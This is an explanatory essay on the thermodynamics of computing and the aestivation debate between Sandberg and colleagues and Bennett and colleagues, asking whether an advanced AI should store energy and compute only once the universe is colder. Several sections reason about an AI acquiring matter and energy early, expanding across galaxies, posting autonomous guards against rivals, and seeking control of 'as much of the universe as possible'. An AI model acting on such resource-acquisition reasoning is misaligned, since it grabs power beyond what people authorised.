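# Would an advanced AI wait for a colder universe before using its resources?

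## Why temperature affects the cost of computing

Erasing information on a computer takes a minimum amount of energy, which is released as heat. This minimum is proportional to the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat, so erasing a bit can take less energy in colder surroundings. The universe is cooling as it expands, so an agent that saves energy for the far future might be able to do much more computing with it than it could today.

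Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) built a theory on this in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They argued that a civilization that wants as much computation as possible should gather resources early and then stay mostly inactive until the universe is colder, which could increase the amount of computation by a factor of about 10^30. They named this strategy aestivation, after the summer dormancy of some animals, and proposed it to explain why astronomers see no aliens. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) replied in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the physics gives no such reason to wait. The same question arises for an advanced AI that has a fixed store of energy, wants as many computing steps from it as possible, and does not care when the steps happen. When it should use the energy depends on which steps must use up energy and on how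 cold the universe will become.

### Energy and usable energy

When an agent uses energy, the total amount stays the same, but less of it can still do work. A tank of hot water beside a tank of cold water can drive an engine, because heat flows from the hot tank to the cold one and the engine turns some of that heat into work. If someone mixes the two tanks instead, the lukewarm water holds as much energy as before, but the engine can no longer run because the temperature difference is gone.

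Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit what is known about it. Mixing hot and cold water raises entropy because the mixed water has far more such arrangements than the separated hot and cold water. The second law of thermodynamics is that the total entropy of an isolated system never falls.

Bennett and colleagues distinguish between reservoirs and baths. A *reservoir* is a finite physical system that an agent controls and can draw work from or push entropy into, such as a battery or the pair of tanks. A *bath* is an environment so large that heat put into it does not change its temperature. The usual example is the cosmic background radiation, the faint radiation that fills all of space, now at about 2.7 kelvin (2.7 degrees above absolute zero). A reservoir's *negentropy* is S_max − S, where S is its entropy and S_max is the most entropy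 it could have with the same energy. When its negentropy reaches zero, the reservoir can do no more work by itself, however much energy it still contains.

### Why erasing a bit costs something

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer connected entropy to computing. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, the conversion factor between temperature and energy. Resetting the cell to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one possible state, so its entropy falls to zero. Because total entropy cannot decrease, the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.

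Temperature comes in at the last step, which Vakili (2026), in *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe*, sets out in the standard way. A bath at temperature T that absorbs heat Q gains entropy Q/T. To gain k ln 2 it must absorb at least

E = kT ln 2

for each bit. This is the Landauer limit.

The basic laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one, so if a computer merges two states of its memory, the difference between them has to be preserved somewhere else. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, points out that the entropy usually leaves as heat but can instead go into disordering something in the surroundings. This qualification matters a great deal for the dispute over waiting. Sandberg and colleagues accept it, and give the example of an ordered collection of spins (the tiny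 magnetic orientations of particles) that could take up the entropy instead. The limit in joules applies when the entropy leaves as heat into a bath.

The amounts are tiny. Garrett (2026) calculates the first two rows below in *Slysh haloes*, a paper on how astronomers might detect very cold alien computers. The third row and the last column follow from the same formula.

| Where the heat goes | Temperature | Least heat per erased bit | Erasures per joule |
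|---|---|---|---|
| A room on Earth | 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| Roughly 800 times Earth's distance from the Sun | 10 K | 9.6 × 10^-23 J | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| The background radiation today | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10^-23 J | 3.8 × 10^22 |

Refrigerating a computer does not lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Suppose a computer at 10 K sits in a room at 300 K. Erasing a bit releases only k × 10 K × ln 2 of heat inside the cold box, but that heat must then be pumped into the room. Garrett gives the least work an ideal refrigerator needs to do this, which is the heat multiplied by (300 − 10)/10. The heat and the work add up to k × 300 K × ln 2, the same energy the erasure would have needed in the warm room. The minimum therefore depends on the temperature of the place where the heat ends up.

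### Computing without erasing

A computer can do much of its work without erasing information. A gate that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1 destroys information, because three different pairs of inputs give 0 and nobody can tell from a 0 which pair produced it. If the gate also kept its inputs, it would destroy none. A computation made entirely of steps that destroy no information is *reversible*, and in principle it need not release heat.

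A long computation that never erases anything fills its memory with intermediate results, and erasing them at the end would use as much energy as erasing them along the way. In the 1970s, Bennett proposed a solution with three stages. The computer first runs the program forwards and stores every intermediate result. It then copies the answer onto blank memory. Finally, it runs the program backwards, undoing each step and removing the stored results until only the input and the copied answer remain.

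The last stage works because the computer is clearing data it could reproduce. If two registers x and y hold the same value, subtracting x from y sets y to zero, and adding x back restores it. Clearing one of two copies known to be identical is therefore reversible, unlike wiping a bit whose value is recorded nowhere else. Bennett argues that a reversible version of a program need not take much more time or memory than the original.

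Even with this trick, the computer needs energy for blank memory and for correcting errors. The answer has to go onto blank bits, and making N blank bits out of random ones takes at least N times kT ln 2 of energy. Errors arise because heat jostles bits out of place and particles occasionally tunnel through the barriers meant to hold them. An error-correcting code can show which bit flipped, and the computer can flip it back, but it then holds a record of where the error fell. Running the program backwards will not clear that record, because no earlier step of the program produced it. The computer can put off erasing the record by moving it onto spare bits, but it has to erase those bits, which takes energy, before using them again. Bennett remarked in 2011 that the thermodynamics of error correction was still in its infancy, so the total energy needed for a very long reversible computation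 is harder to state than the energy needed for one erasure.

The energy a computation uses also depends on its speed. Bennett and colleagues point out that in realistic models of reversible computers, running the computation at a finite rate produces entropy at every step, much as friction does, and that doubling the time per step halves the entropy it produces. This reduction comes from computing slowly rather than from delaying the start.

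### What experiments have found

For half a century no one could measure heat on this scale. The first direct test of Landauer's limit, published in 2012, used a microscopic bead in a pair of optical traps as the bit. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) give the full account in *Information and thermodynamics*. As the experimenters erased the bit more slowly, the average heat released fell and then levelled off at Landauer's value.

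Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, ran a cleaner version of the experiment and added a control. They tracked a fluorescent particle 200 nanometers across as it drifted in water, and used voltages to push it as though it sat in a landscape with two valleys, one for 0 and one for 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the ridge between the valleys, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the ridge and removed the tilt, so that the particle ended on the right wherever it had started. Extrapolated to very slow cycles, the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with the predicted kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT. They then repeated the procedure without the tilt. The particle ended in either valley at random, so the cycle had erased nothing, and the work dropped to about 0.05 kT. This supports Landauer's reasoning more strongly than the match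 to 0.693 alone, because nearly the same manipulation took almost no work when it didn't destroy information.

The newest work is mostly about speed and low temperatures. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a tiny vibrating lever as a one-bit memory. A slow erasure came within 1% of the Landauer limit, and the energy needed above that limit was inversely proportional to the erasure's duration. Very fast erasures did not follow this rule, because the lever heated up before it could pass its energy to the air.

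*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at 4.2 K that stored a bit in the position of a vortex, a small whirl of current in a superconducting film. The apparatus drove the vortex back and forth continuously, which is not an erasure, so the figure for erasure energy comes from a simulation fitted to the measurements. At 150,000 cycles a second, it is about five times Landauer's limit at that temperature. That is roughly a fourteenth of the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at room temperature, not counting the energy used by the refrigerator.

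There is also experimental evidence for reversible computing. In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025) moved bits around a superconducting ring and dissipated less than kT ln 2 per move, at frequencies up to about 1.4 billion cycles a second. This doesn't violate Landauer's limit, because moving a bit doesn't erase it. But moving a bit is the simplest operation a computer performs, and a full reversible processor at such energies would be a much larger achievement. In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) reports that even silicon circuits designed to recover part of their switching energy move thousands of kT at each logic node. The Landauer limit constrains what an extremely capable agent could do, but today's data centers operate far above it.

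### How cold the universe will get

The background radiation is left over from the hot early universe. Its temperature was about 3,000 K when it was released, and the expansion of space has been stretching its waves ever since. Longer waves mean colder radiation, so each time distances in the universe double, its temperature halves. *The Evolution of the Cosmic Microwave Background* (Zibin, Moss and Scott, 2007) estimates that the temperature is now falling by one millionth of a degree every 5,000 years.

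In the far future the decline should become exponential. Matter thins out as space expands, but dark energy, the unexplained component that is speeding up the expansion, keeps the same density in the standard model. Once it is all that counts, the universe grows by the same proportion in each equal stretch of time. If H is that constant rate of expansion and T0 the temperature at the start, then

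T(t) = T0 e^(-Ht),

which means that the temperature halves roughly every ten billion years.

The same constant dark energy also stops the cooling. In a universe that expands at a fixed rate, every observer has a horizon, a distance beyond which nothing can ever reach them. Quantum theory predicts that this horizon gives off faint thermal radiation, with a temperature proportional to H (H/2π in physicists' natural units). Sandberg and colleagues calculate a temperature of about 2.7 × 10^-30 K. This is called the *de Sitter temperature*, after the astronomer Willem de Sitter, who first described such a universe. The background radiation, now at 2.7 K, has to halve in temperature about a hundred times to get that cold. Zibin and colleagues estimate that this will take about one trillion years, while Sandberg and colleagues estimate 1.4 trillion. After that, the horizon's radiation swamps the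 background radiation, and the energy needed to erase a bit settles at around 2.6 × 10^-53 joules. Vakili also finds that this energy settles at a constant value, but uses the horizon's temperature in Landauer's formula from the outset. By that calculation, in a universe containing only matter, the energy would keep falling in proportion to one over the age of the universe.

Both the date and the floor are less certain than the formula suggests. *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, an earlier paper on computing in the far future, warns that other sources of light, such as decaying black holes, will probably keep space warmer than the horizon for many orders of magnitude longer. Dark energy may also not be constant. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) attributes the evidence for change to combined data from galaxy surveys,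 exploding stars and the background radiation, which disagreed with a constant value at up to 4.2 standard deviations. The review also reports an analysis that finds no such evidence. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), from the galaxy survey central to the debate, gives about 3 standard deviations when its measurements of galaxy spacing are combined with the background radiation, and 1.9 from the survey's data alone. Physicists usually require five to claim a discovery. If dark energy fades, H will keep falling, and so will the floor. The trillion-year figure is best read as a prediction of the standard model.

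### Taking resources, spending them, and releasing an AI

An AI could acquire resources very long before it uses them. *Acquisition* means taking control of matter and energy, and *use* means consuming them for computation or anything else. The civilizations that Sandberg and colleagues describe expand early and fast, while matter is still within reach, and then store what they have gathered. An agent that plans to compute in a trillion years may therefore still have strong reasons to acquire resources quickly now.

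*Deployment* is a decision by people to release an AI system or let it act at scale. A company could deploy a system this year that acquires its first asteroid centuries from now and then leaves it unused for a very long time. The temperature of the background radiation directly affects only the use of resources. Whether it also affects acquisition depends on what the agent wants and whom it has to compete with, and it can affect deployment only through what people expect the system to do.

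## The case for waiting

The idea of sleeping until the universe is colder is older than the aestivation paper. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could continue forever on a finite supply of energy. Astronomers then thought that the expansion of the universe was slowing and that space would keep cooling towards absolute zero. Dyson concluded that life could last forever if it spent more and more of its time hibernating.

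### Dyson's plan and its critics

Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on its material, so an engineer could in principle rebuild it to work at a lower temperature. At half the temperature, the rebuilt mind would have the same thoughts half as fast and use a quarter of the power. Each joule would therefore support twice as many thoughts.

Waste heat limits how far a society can cool. Its power use falls with the square of its temperature, but the maximum rate at which it can radiate heat falls with the cube. Below a certain temperature, it would produce heat faster than it could radiate it away. If it stays awake, it must stop cooling at that temperature and use energy at a fixed minimum rate until none is left.

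Hibernation avoids this because a sleeping society produces almost no heat but can go on radiating the heat it made while awake. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, give a simple version of the scheme. The temperature falls with time as t^(-p), and the fraction of time spent awake falls in the same proportion. Then

total thoughts ∝ ∫ t^(-2p) dt and total energy ∝ ∫ t^(-3p) dt.

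If p is more than 1/3 and at most 1/2, the number of thoughts grows without limit while the total energy used stays finite. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could live forever on the energy the Sun radiates in several hours.

Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that the plan fails. If dark energy is constant, space has a lowest temperature, so the energy needed per thought stops falling and a finite store allows only finitely many thoughts. Hibernation also needs an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. Their most general argument is that a finite machine loses energy whenever it erases information, and it has only a finite number of lower-energy states to drop into.

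Freese and Kinney agree that constant dark energy would make Dyson's plan fail, but find that it can work if dark energy weakens, because the lowest temperature then keeps falling. They add that new low-energy states would keep becoming available in such a universe, though they call this argument speculative. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted that the plan fails if the expansion keeps accelerating. He answered the other criticisms by suggesting that life might run on analog computers, which use continuous quantities instead of separate digits.

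All of this is about living forever. Krauss and Starkman put the limits they describe at more than 10^50 years from now, but an agent that wants to sleep for a trillion (10^12) years needs an alarm clock that lasts only that long. Sandberg and colleagues accept that computation must eventually end, and ask how an agent can do as much of it as possible before then.

### How waiting could multiply computation by 10^30

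Suppose that an agent has stored an amount of energy E. Even if it computes reversibly wherever it can, it has to erase some bits. If it releases the resulting heat into a bath at temperature T, the number of bits it can erase is at most

N = E / (kT ln 2).

Halving the temperature of the surroundings doubles the number of bits that a given amount of energy can erase. Refrigerating the computer saves no energy overall, so the AI does best to release its heat into the coldest large surroundings it can find. In the far future, that will be the cosmic background radiation.

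N therefore doubles roughly every ten billion years while the energy stays in storage. The doubling stops when the background reaches the de Sitter temperature, which Sandberg and colleagues expect in about 1.4 trillion years. By then, a joule will be enough to erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today.

The paper illustrates the size of this factor using the Earth's mass. An agent that converted all of that mass into energy and spent it at the lowest temperature could erase more bits than one that converted the entire observable universe into energy and spent it today. The first agent could erase about a hundred times as many bits, even though the universe has about 10^28 times the Earth's mass.

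In *Where are the aliens?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) introduce an interview with Sandberg by explaining why anyone would want so much computation. They say that computation probably produces conscious minds, so doing twice as much of it is like living twice as long. In April 2019 they added a note that a new paper strongly disputed the physics. The dispute is over whether the agent must release its entropy as heat into the background. Bennett and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to, because an agent with unused negentropy can erase bits without waiting for the background to cool.

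Even if Sandberg and colleagues are right about the physics, the agent might reasonably stop waiting much earlier. Cooling makes memory errors caused by heat far rarer, but does not prevent those caused by quantum tunneling. For a memory spread across a supercluster, a vast group of galaxy clusters, they estimate that tunneling becomes the main cause of errors at about 10^-8 K. The background should get that cold in around 270 billion years. After that, further cooling would still reduce the energy needed for each erasure, but not the number of errors to correct. Stopping there multiplies the erasures per joule by about 270 million, which is far less than the 10^30 from the full wait but takes only a fifth of the time.

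### Why it helps to compute slowly

A working computer warms itself, so cold surroundings are not enough to keep it cold. Sandberg and colleagues model the civilization as a sphere of radius r that uses power P and radiates it away as heat. Its temperature is

T = [P/(4πσr²) + T_dS⁴]^(1/4),

where T_dS is the de Sitter temperature and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates an object's temperature to the heat it radiates. For a sphere 50 megaparsecs (about 160 million light-years) in radius, using a single watt keeps the temperature near 2.8 × 10^-11 K. That is extremely cold, but it is still ten billion billion times the de Sitter temperature. At one watt, the sphere could erase 3.8 × 10^33 bits per second.

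When the computer's own heat matters more than the background, its temperature T rises as P^(1/4), where P is the power it uses. It erases P/(kT ln 2) bits per second, so its speed rises as P^(3/4). But a fixed energy store E lasts for a time E/P, so the total number of erasures is E/(kT ln 2), which falls as P^(-1/4).

An agent that raises its power 10,000-fold becomes ten times hotter. It erases bits 1,000 times as fast but uses up its energy 10,000 times as fast, so it erases only a tenth as many bits in total. An agent with plenty of time should therefore use its energy slowly. If it has a deadline, it should spread its energy use over all the time available. The total number of bits it can erase then grows as the fourth root of that time.

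The paper applies this to a civilization that converts the ordinary matter of a whole supercluster into energy. The table gives the paper's three scenarios. The gains in the last column and the duration in the last row follow from the paper's figures.

| Scenario | Working temperature | Power | How long the energy lasts | Total erasures | Gain over spending at 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish before protons decay | 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 5.7 × 10^21 W, like a dim red dwarf star | 10^33 years | 10^80 as printed; about 10^90 when recalculated | About 360,000 |
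| Stop where tunneling takes over | 10^-8 K | 10^10 W, like a large power plant | 5.7 × 10^44 years | 10^93 | About 270 million |
| Get as close as possible to the lowest temperature | About 10^-30 K | About 10^-75 W | Roughly 10^130 years | 10^115 | About 10^30 |

The first total, 10^80, is an error that also appears in the journal version. Sandberg and colleagues' figures for power, duration and temperature imply about 10^90 erasures. The printed total cannot be right, because the same energy spent today at 2.7 K would already allow about 10^85.

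A more serious problem is that the second and third scenarios last far longer than the deadline in the first. Some theories predict that protons eventually decay. Nobody has seen this happen, and the proton's estimated lifetime is at least 10^34 years. If protons do decay soon after that, the agent's computers, like all ordinary matter, will fall apart long before it can finish either of the slower plans. The gain from cold surroundings would then be a factor of several hundred thousand. The wait would also be shorter, because cooling the background below the computer's own working temperature brings little further benefit. The background should reach that temperature, 7.6 × 10^-6 K, after about 18 halvings, which would take somewhat under 200 billion years.

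In the slowest scenario, at 10^-30 K, the sphere needs about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mind would not notice the pauses if its sense of time depended on how fast it computed. Distance also limits speed, since a signal takes 326 million years to cross the sphere. The delay matters little if the work divides into independent parts, such as running many separate minds. But if every step needs the latest results from everywhere else, the whole system can take only one step per crossing. Even then, 10^34 years would leave time for about 10^25 steps.

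### Why not start now, or wait forever?

The authors argue that it would be a mistake for an agent to start computing at once and let the universe cool in the meantime. The number of erasures per joule grows exponentially with the delay, they say, so any energy spent early is used very inefficiently. They think this holds even when the wait is a tiny fraction of the agent's life, as a trillion years would be for an agent with 10^33 years ahead of it.

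This is true of each joule, but it matters less for the plan as a whole. If the agent starts today and spends its energy at a constant rate over 10^33 years, it uses only about one part in 10^21 of its store in the first 1.4 trillion years, so it loses almost nothing by starting early. At the power in the first scenario, it could still erase about 10^44 bits per second at today's temperature, which is a large amount of computation by any human standard. The argument for waiting is therefore a strong reason not to spend much now, but only a very weak reason to be completely inactive.

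The opposite worry is that the agent would never start. If it can always do more with its energy by waiting another year, it will wait every year and never compute anything. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". They answer that the background eventually reaches its lowest temperature, after which waiting brings no benefit and the agent's stores and machines continue to suffer slow damage. If the universe had no lowest temperature, the decay of matter or the agent's own waste heat would eventually give it a reason to start.

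David Brin, an astrophysicist and science fiction writer, made a different objection when Gizmodo reported on the paper. He compared the plan to the problem of deciding when to launch a spaceship if next year's ship will always be faster. He argued that a sleeping civilization gives up all the computing it could have done in warmer times. Sandberg replied that the situation is like having a limited amount of money to spend on cakes after Christmas, while the price falls each day until it reaches a minimum. Anyone who wants as much cake as possible should wait until the price stops falling, because every cake bought early means fewer cakes overall.

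Sandberg's reply works for energy that will still be there later, such as the energy in a planet or a cloud of gas, because using it now reduces what the agent can do in the future. Brin's argument is stronger for energy that the agent would otherwise lose. A star's light spreads into space whether or not anyone collects it, so an agent that computes with it gives up nothing unless it could have stored that energy or stopped the star from shining. But Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star like the Sun radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. An agent able to turn matter directly into energy could therefore use the starlight now and save nearly all of the matter for later.

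Sandberg told Gizmodo that he did not believe the aestivation hypothesis, and had investigated it because scientists should check the ideas they favor less. But he also thought that humanity might want to consider the strategy in a few billion years. These views are compatible, since waiting could be a good plan even if no aliens are doing it.

### Expanding first and leaving guards

Under this plan, the agent spreads out before it sleeps, because the expansion of space is carrying galaxies out of reach. The authors cite estimates that clusters of galaxies will be isolated from one another in roughly 100 to 120 billion years, well before even the earlier stopping point of 270 billion years. If the agent slept first, most of the universe's matter would be permanently beyond its reach when it woke.

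Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a region 100 megaparsecs in size contains about 3 × 10^47 kilograms of matter, most of it dark matter, which the agent may or may not be able to use. Probes traveling at half the speed of light could reach about 1,900 times as much, and probes at 99% of the speed of light nearly 70,000 times as much. Waiting until the universe cools to 10^-8 K multiplies the erasures from each joule by 270 million. They therefore conclude that an agent would do better to wait with one supercluster than to collect everything within reach and use it early. But the gains from expanding and waiting multiply, so an agent that wants as much computation as possible has reason to expand early and still wait to use what it collects.

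A sleeping civilization also has to protect what it has taken. Wiblin and Harris point out that waiting is useless if the sleeper wakes to find that another civilization has used up the energy. The paper proposes leaving autonomous machines on watch to stop newcomers from wasting resources and any part of the sleeping civilization from starting early. Individual machines would fail over such long periods, but the civilization could keep many copies. The paper cites a result that a system which adds backups at a slow, logarithmic rate has some chance of surviving forever, or at least until matter itself decays. This partly answers Krauss and Starkman's worry about broken alarm clocks.

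The sleepers would have to settle the rules beforehand, because distant regions eventually lose contact with each other. In a later interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Sandberg asked how to write a contract to be woken in a billion or a trillion years and be fairly sure that someone would honor it.

### What carries over to a single AI

As an explanation of the empty sky, the aestivation hypothesis rests on six assumptions:

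1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. They can spread over large regions and control what is there.
3. They have solved their internal coordination problems.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilizations.
5. At least some mature civilizations choose to aestivate.
6. Aestivation is mostly invisible from outside.

The first, fifth and sixth matter only for explaining why we see no other civilizations. An AI's reasons for waiting to use its own energy don't depend on whether others matured early or chose to wait, or on whether others can see it.

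The third assumption may be easier for an AI to meet. The authors treat each civilization as what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*, meaning it has one highest-level decision-maker that can settle disputes within it. An AI with one stable set of goals might already be a singleton, while a civilization of billions of people would have to become one. The AI could lose this advantage if it spread across many star systems, because its copies would have to keep to the same plan for billions of years without being able to consult each other. The fourth assumption applies equally to an AI, because rivals could take its stored energy as easily as a civilization's.

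The wait might also seem short to an AI. The authors suggest that an advanced civilization might exist as software and could slow down or pause itself, so that a trillion years would seem to pass in a moment. They argue that even a somewhat impatient civilization might therefore wait. An AI is already software, so it would need no new technology to pause itself, though it would still need hardware that could preserve it for that long.

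The second assumption has the greatest effect on the numbers. An AI could follow the plan with the resources of one planetary system, but its gain would be smaller because a smaller computer has less surface from which to radiate heat. By the paper's formula, a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit that used one watt would settle at about 9 × 10^-5 K. It could erase about 10^27 bits per second, and each joule would erase about 30,000 times as many bits as at today's background temperature. Most of that gain would be available after about 150 billion years. To do much better, the AI would have to use even less power or build a far larger radiator. The factor of 10^30 applies only to an agent that is both enormous and extremely slow.

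## The case that waiting gains nothing while usable resources remain

In a reply published in *Foundations of Physics*, Bennett and colleagues argue that an agent does not have to release its waste heat into the cosmic background radiation. They argue that the scarce resource is negentropy, and that one bit of it erases one bit of error whatever the background temperature.

The critique first summarizes the argument for waiting, and Sandberg confirmed that the summary was fair. The argument treats negentropy as the fundamental resource for computing but measures it in joules, because ordered stores of anything other than energy seem to make up only a small part of what nature provides. The dispute is about whether negentropy can safely be measured this way.

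### A model in which waiting pays

Sandberg and colleagues did not specify a detailed physical model, so Bennett and colleagues built one for them. It has four parts:

- A memory tape of N bits, all set to 0 at the start. A computer outside the model makes occasional errors and swaps them onto the tape, which slowly fills with random bits.
- A reservoir that can supply a large but finite amount of work and can take in almost no entropy.
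- A bath, standing for the background radiation, whose temperature T falls on a fixed schedule.
- An erasing machine that uses work to move entropy from the tape into the bath.

They suggest two designs for the machine. One is a Szilard engine, a box holding a single gas particle. The machine can swap the particle's position, left or right, with the value of a bit. The other is an ideal refrigerator that cools the tape until almost every bit settles at 0, which works if a 0 has very slightly less energy than a 1.

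To clear a tape of N random bits, the agent must move their entropy elsewhere. The reservoir can't take it and the machine has too few internal states to hold it, so all of it goes into the bath as heat. The reservoir must then supply at least the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 of work per bit, or NkT ln 2 for the whole tape. In this model the case for waiting is correct, because the same work clears more tapes when the bath is colder.

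### The assumption that fails

The problem is that the model works only if the reservoir has very few possible states, separated by enormous gaps in energy. A raised weight would qualify if its height were the only thing about it that could change. Lowering the weight provides work, but its height can't store random bits. But a real weight is made of atoms, which can take in entropy by warming up.

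Bennett and colleagues say the mistake comes from confusing energy with free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. They note that the universe is full of systems that are out of equilibrium with one another and can therefore absorb more entropy. The number of bits an agent can erase with a reservoir is at most the reservoir's negentropy, S_max − S, divided by k ln 2. This formula does not include the background temperature.

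The engine that runs between a hot tank of water and a cold one can power the erasing machine, which pumps entropy from the tape into the cold tank, where it arrives as heat. The agent can keep erasing until both tanks reach the same temperature.

The paper gives no figures for this, but they are easy to work out. Take one kilogram of water at 360 K and another at 280 K. No energy leaves the tanks, so both end at 320 K. If C is the heat capacity of each tank (about 4,200 joules per kelvin), their combined entropy rises by

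C ln(320² / (360 × 280)),

or about 66 joules per kelvin. That is enough to erase about 7 × 10^24 bits, and the number would be the same if the sky outside were a billion times colder.

There are exceptions, such as a hypothetical reservoir that has room for more entropy but no reversible way to add it. Bennett and colleagues reply that such cases need special restrictions that do not follow from the laws of thermodynamics, and that ordinary matter can clearly absorb huge amounts of entropy.

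### What an early erasure costs later

After the erasures, the water still holds all its energy. At 320 K it is far warmer than space, so the agent can use it again later by releasing its heat into the background. Suppose the agent waits until the background has cooled to 0.3 K, which should take 30 to 40 billion years. The two kilograms of water hold more than a million joules of heat, and at 0.3 K each joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10^23 bits, so the agent could then erase more than 3 × 10^29 bits.

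The early erasures reduce this later total very slightly. Each one leaves k ln 2 of entropy in the water. The agent must eventually push that entropy into the background, which uses up the capacity for one later erasure. By the reasoning of Sandberg and colleagues, an erasure now could use up the capacity for as many as 10^30 later ones. Bennett and colleagues agree that an agent "eats the seed corn" if it pushes entropy into the background while the background is still warm, but they argue that it doesn't have to do so.

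By the same numbers, their reply leaves much of the original argument intact. In this example, the agent can erase 7 × 10^24 bits now without losing anything overall, but it can erase over 40,000 times as many once the background is cold. It has no reason to be inactive in the meantime, but it will still do nearly all of its computing later.

The balance would be different for a reservoir with more negentropy per joule. Black holes are the extreme case, because they get colder as they get larger. Sandberg and colleagues themselves note that the largest ones are already far colder than the background. They calculate that a black hole with a billion times the Sun's mass will stay colder than the background for another 520 billion years. An agent that could put its entropy into one would have much less reason to wait for the background to cool.

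### When only the cold sky is left

Once the agent has used up every difference within its reservoir, the reservoir is at a single temperature, T_R. The reservoir can do no more work by itself, but it can still drive an engine by releasing heat into a colder bath. Bennett and colleagues agree that the agent gains by waiting at this stage.

They calculate by how much. When an ideal engine takes a little heat dQ from a reservoir that is currently at temperature T′, it turns dQ(1 − T/T′) into work and passes the rest to the bath at temperature T. If the reservoir's heat capacity C is constant, adding up the work as it cools from T_R to T gives

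W = CT (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

At the Landauer limit, the number of erasures is

N = (C / k ln 2) (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

They then compare a greedy agent, which uses any temperature difference as soon as it appears, with a patient agent, which waits until the bath has stopped cooling and then uses the whole difference at once.

The paper does not work through an example, but the formula makes it easy. Suppose the reservoir starts at 300 K and the bath cools from 3 K to 0.3 K. The table gives the bracket in the formula, summed over all the rounds of erasing. Multiplying that sum by C/(k ln 2) gives the number of bits.

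| What the agent does | Total of the bracket |
|---|---|
| Spends everything it can at 3 K, then stops | 94 |
| Spends at 3 K, then again in ten small rounds as the bath cools to 0.3 K | 95 |
| Spends at 3 K, waits, then spends again at 0.3 K | 101 |
| Waits and spends only at 0.3 K | 992 |

An agent that uses its resources at 3 K and returns at 0.3 K adds only about 7 to its total, because its reservoir has already cooled to 3 K and lost 99% of its heat. Each remaining joule can erase ten times as many bits at 0.3 K as at 3 K, but very few joules remain.

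Coming back more often reduces the total number of erasures. If the agent halves the temperature drop between rounds, it gets twice as many rounds but only about a quarter as many erasures from each. In the limit of a perfectly greedy agent, the later rounds add nothing. The patient agent does about ten times better because its bath is ten times colder, which is the pattern Sandberg and colleagues predict. Real materials hold less heat per degree near absolute zero, so the exact figures would differ.

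### Walling off part of the sky

Bennett and colleagues then argue that even an agent with an exhausted reservoir can usually go on erasing without losing any of its later gains. It needs only a small amount of insulating matter to build a large container, empty except for background radiation at the same temperature as the radiation outside. The agent now has two finite reservoirs, a warm one and a cold one, and can run its engine between them as it did with the two tanks. When they reach the same temperature, it builds another container.

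Unlike heat released into the open sky, this heat stays inside the walls, in the radiation that absorbed it, so the agent can release it later, when the background is colder.

The containers would have to be enormous. By the standard formula for thermal radiation, a cubic kilometer of today's background radiation holds about 40 millionths of a joule. To absorb one joule without warming by more than a fifth, a container would need to be nearly 30 kilometers on each side. Each joule absorbed at that temperature would still allow more than 10^22 erasures, so the scheme isn't absurd, but its scale depends on how much matter the agent has for walls.

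Bennett and colleagues conclude that an agent has no reason to delay erasing bits until it has met two conditions:

1. It controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to prevent any process that would waste negentropy, either within the matter or between the matter and the background.
2. It has used up all the differences within that matter, so that everything is at the same temperature.

The universe would then look much as it did before stars and galaxies formed. It looks nothing like that today, and the agent might need eons of computing to bring it to that state. An agent that can reach very little, such as an AI confined to one planetary system, would meet the conditions more easily because it would run out of matter to exploit much sooner than one that could spread across galaxies. It would therefore have to decide sooner whether to wait.

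The cooling of the universe also gives an agent a reason to take more matter. A rock at 2.7 K could not supply work if the universe stayed at 2.7 K. But if the universe cools and the agent insulates the rock, the rock will eventually be warmer than the sky and can then supply work. The agent can also use the rock to build containers. Bennett and colleagues therefore describe the falling temperature as an additional incentive to control as much of the universe as possible, including its inert parts. They add that this reasoning is not specific to computing and applies equally to an agent that wants to rearrange galaxies as works of art and loses energy only to friction.

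### Running cold and running slowly

Sandberg and colleagues also count on a colder universe to reduce errors. They accept that an agent could refrigerate its computer today, but say that cooling necessarily wastes energy because the surroundings are warm.

Bennett and colleagues call this incorrect. Suppose an agent has a charged battery and two blocks at the same temperature. It can use the battery to pump heat from one block to the other, making one cold and the other hot. The battery's negentropy is now stored as a temperature difference, and the agent can recharge the battery by running the pump backwards as an engine. In the ideal case, it loses nothing. Letting heat flow freely from a warm computer into a cold bath is more wasteful, because that heat could have driven an engine. So the agent has a good reason to keep its computer cold, but it can do this without waiting for the universe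 to cool.

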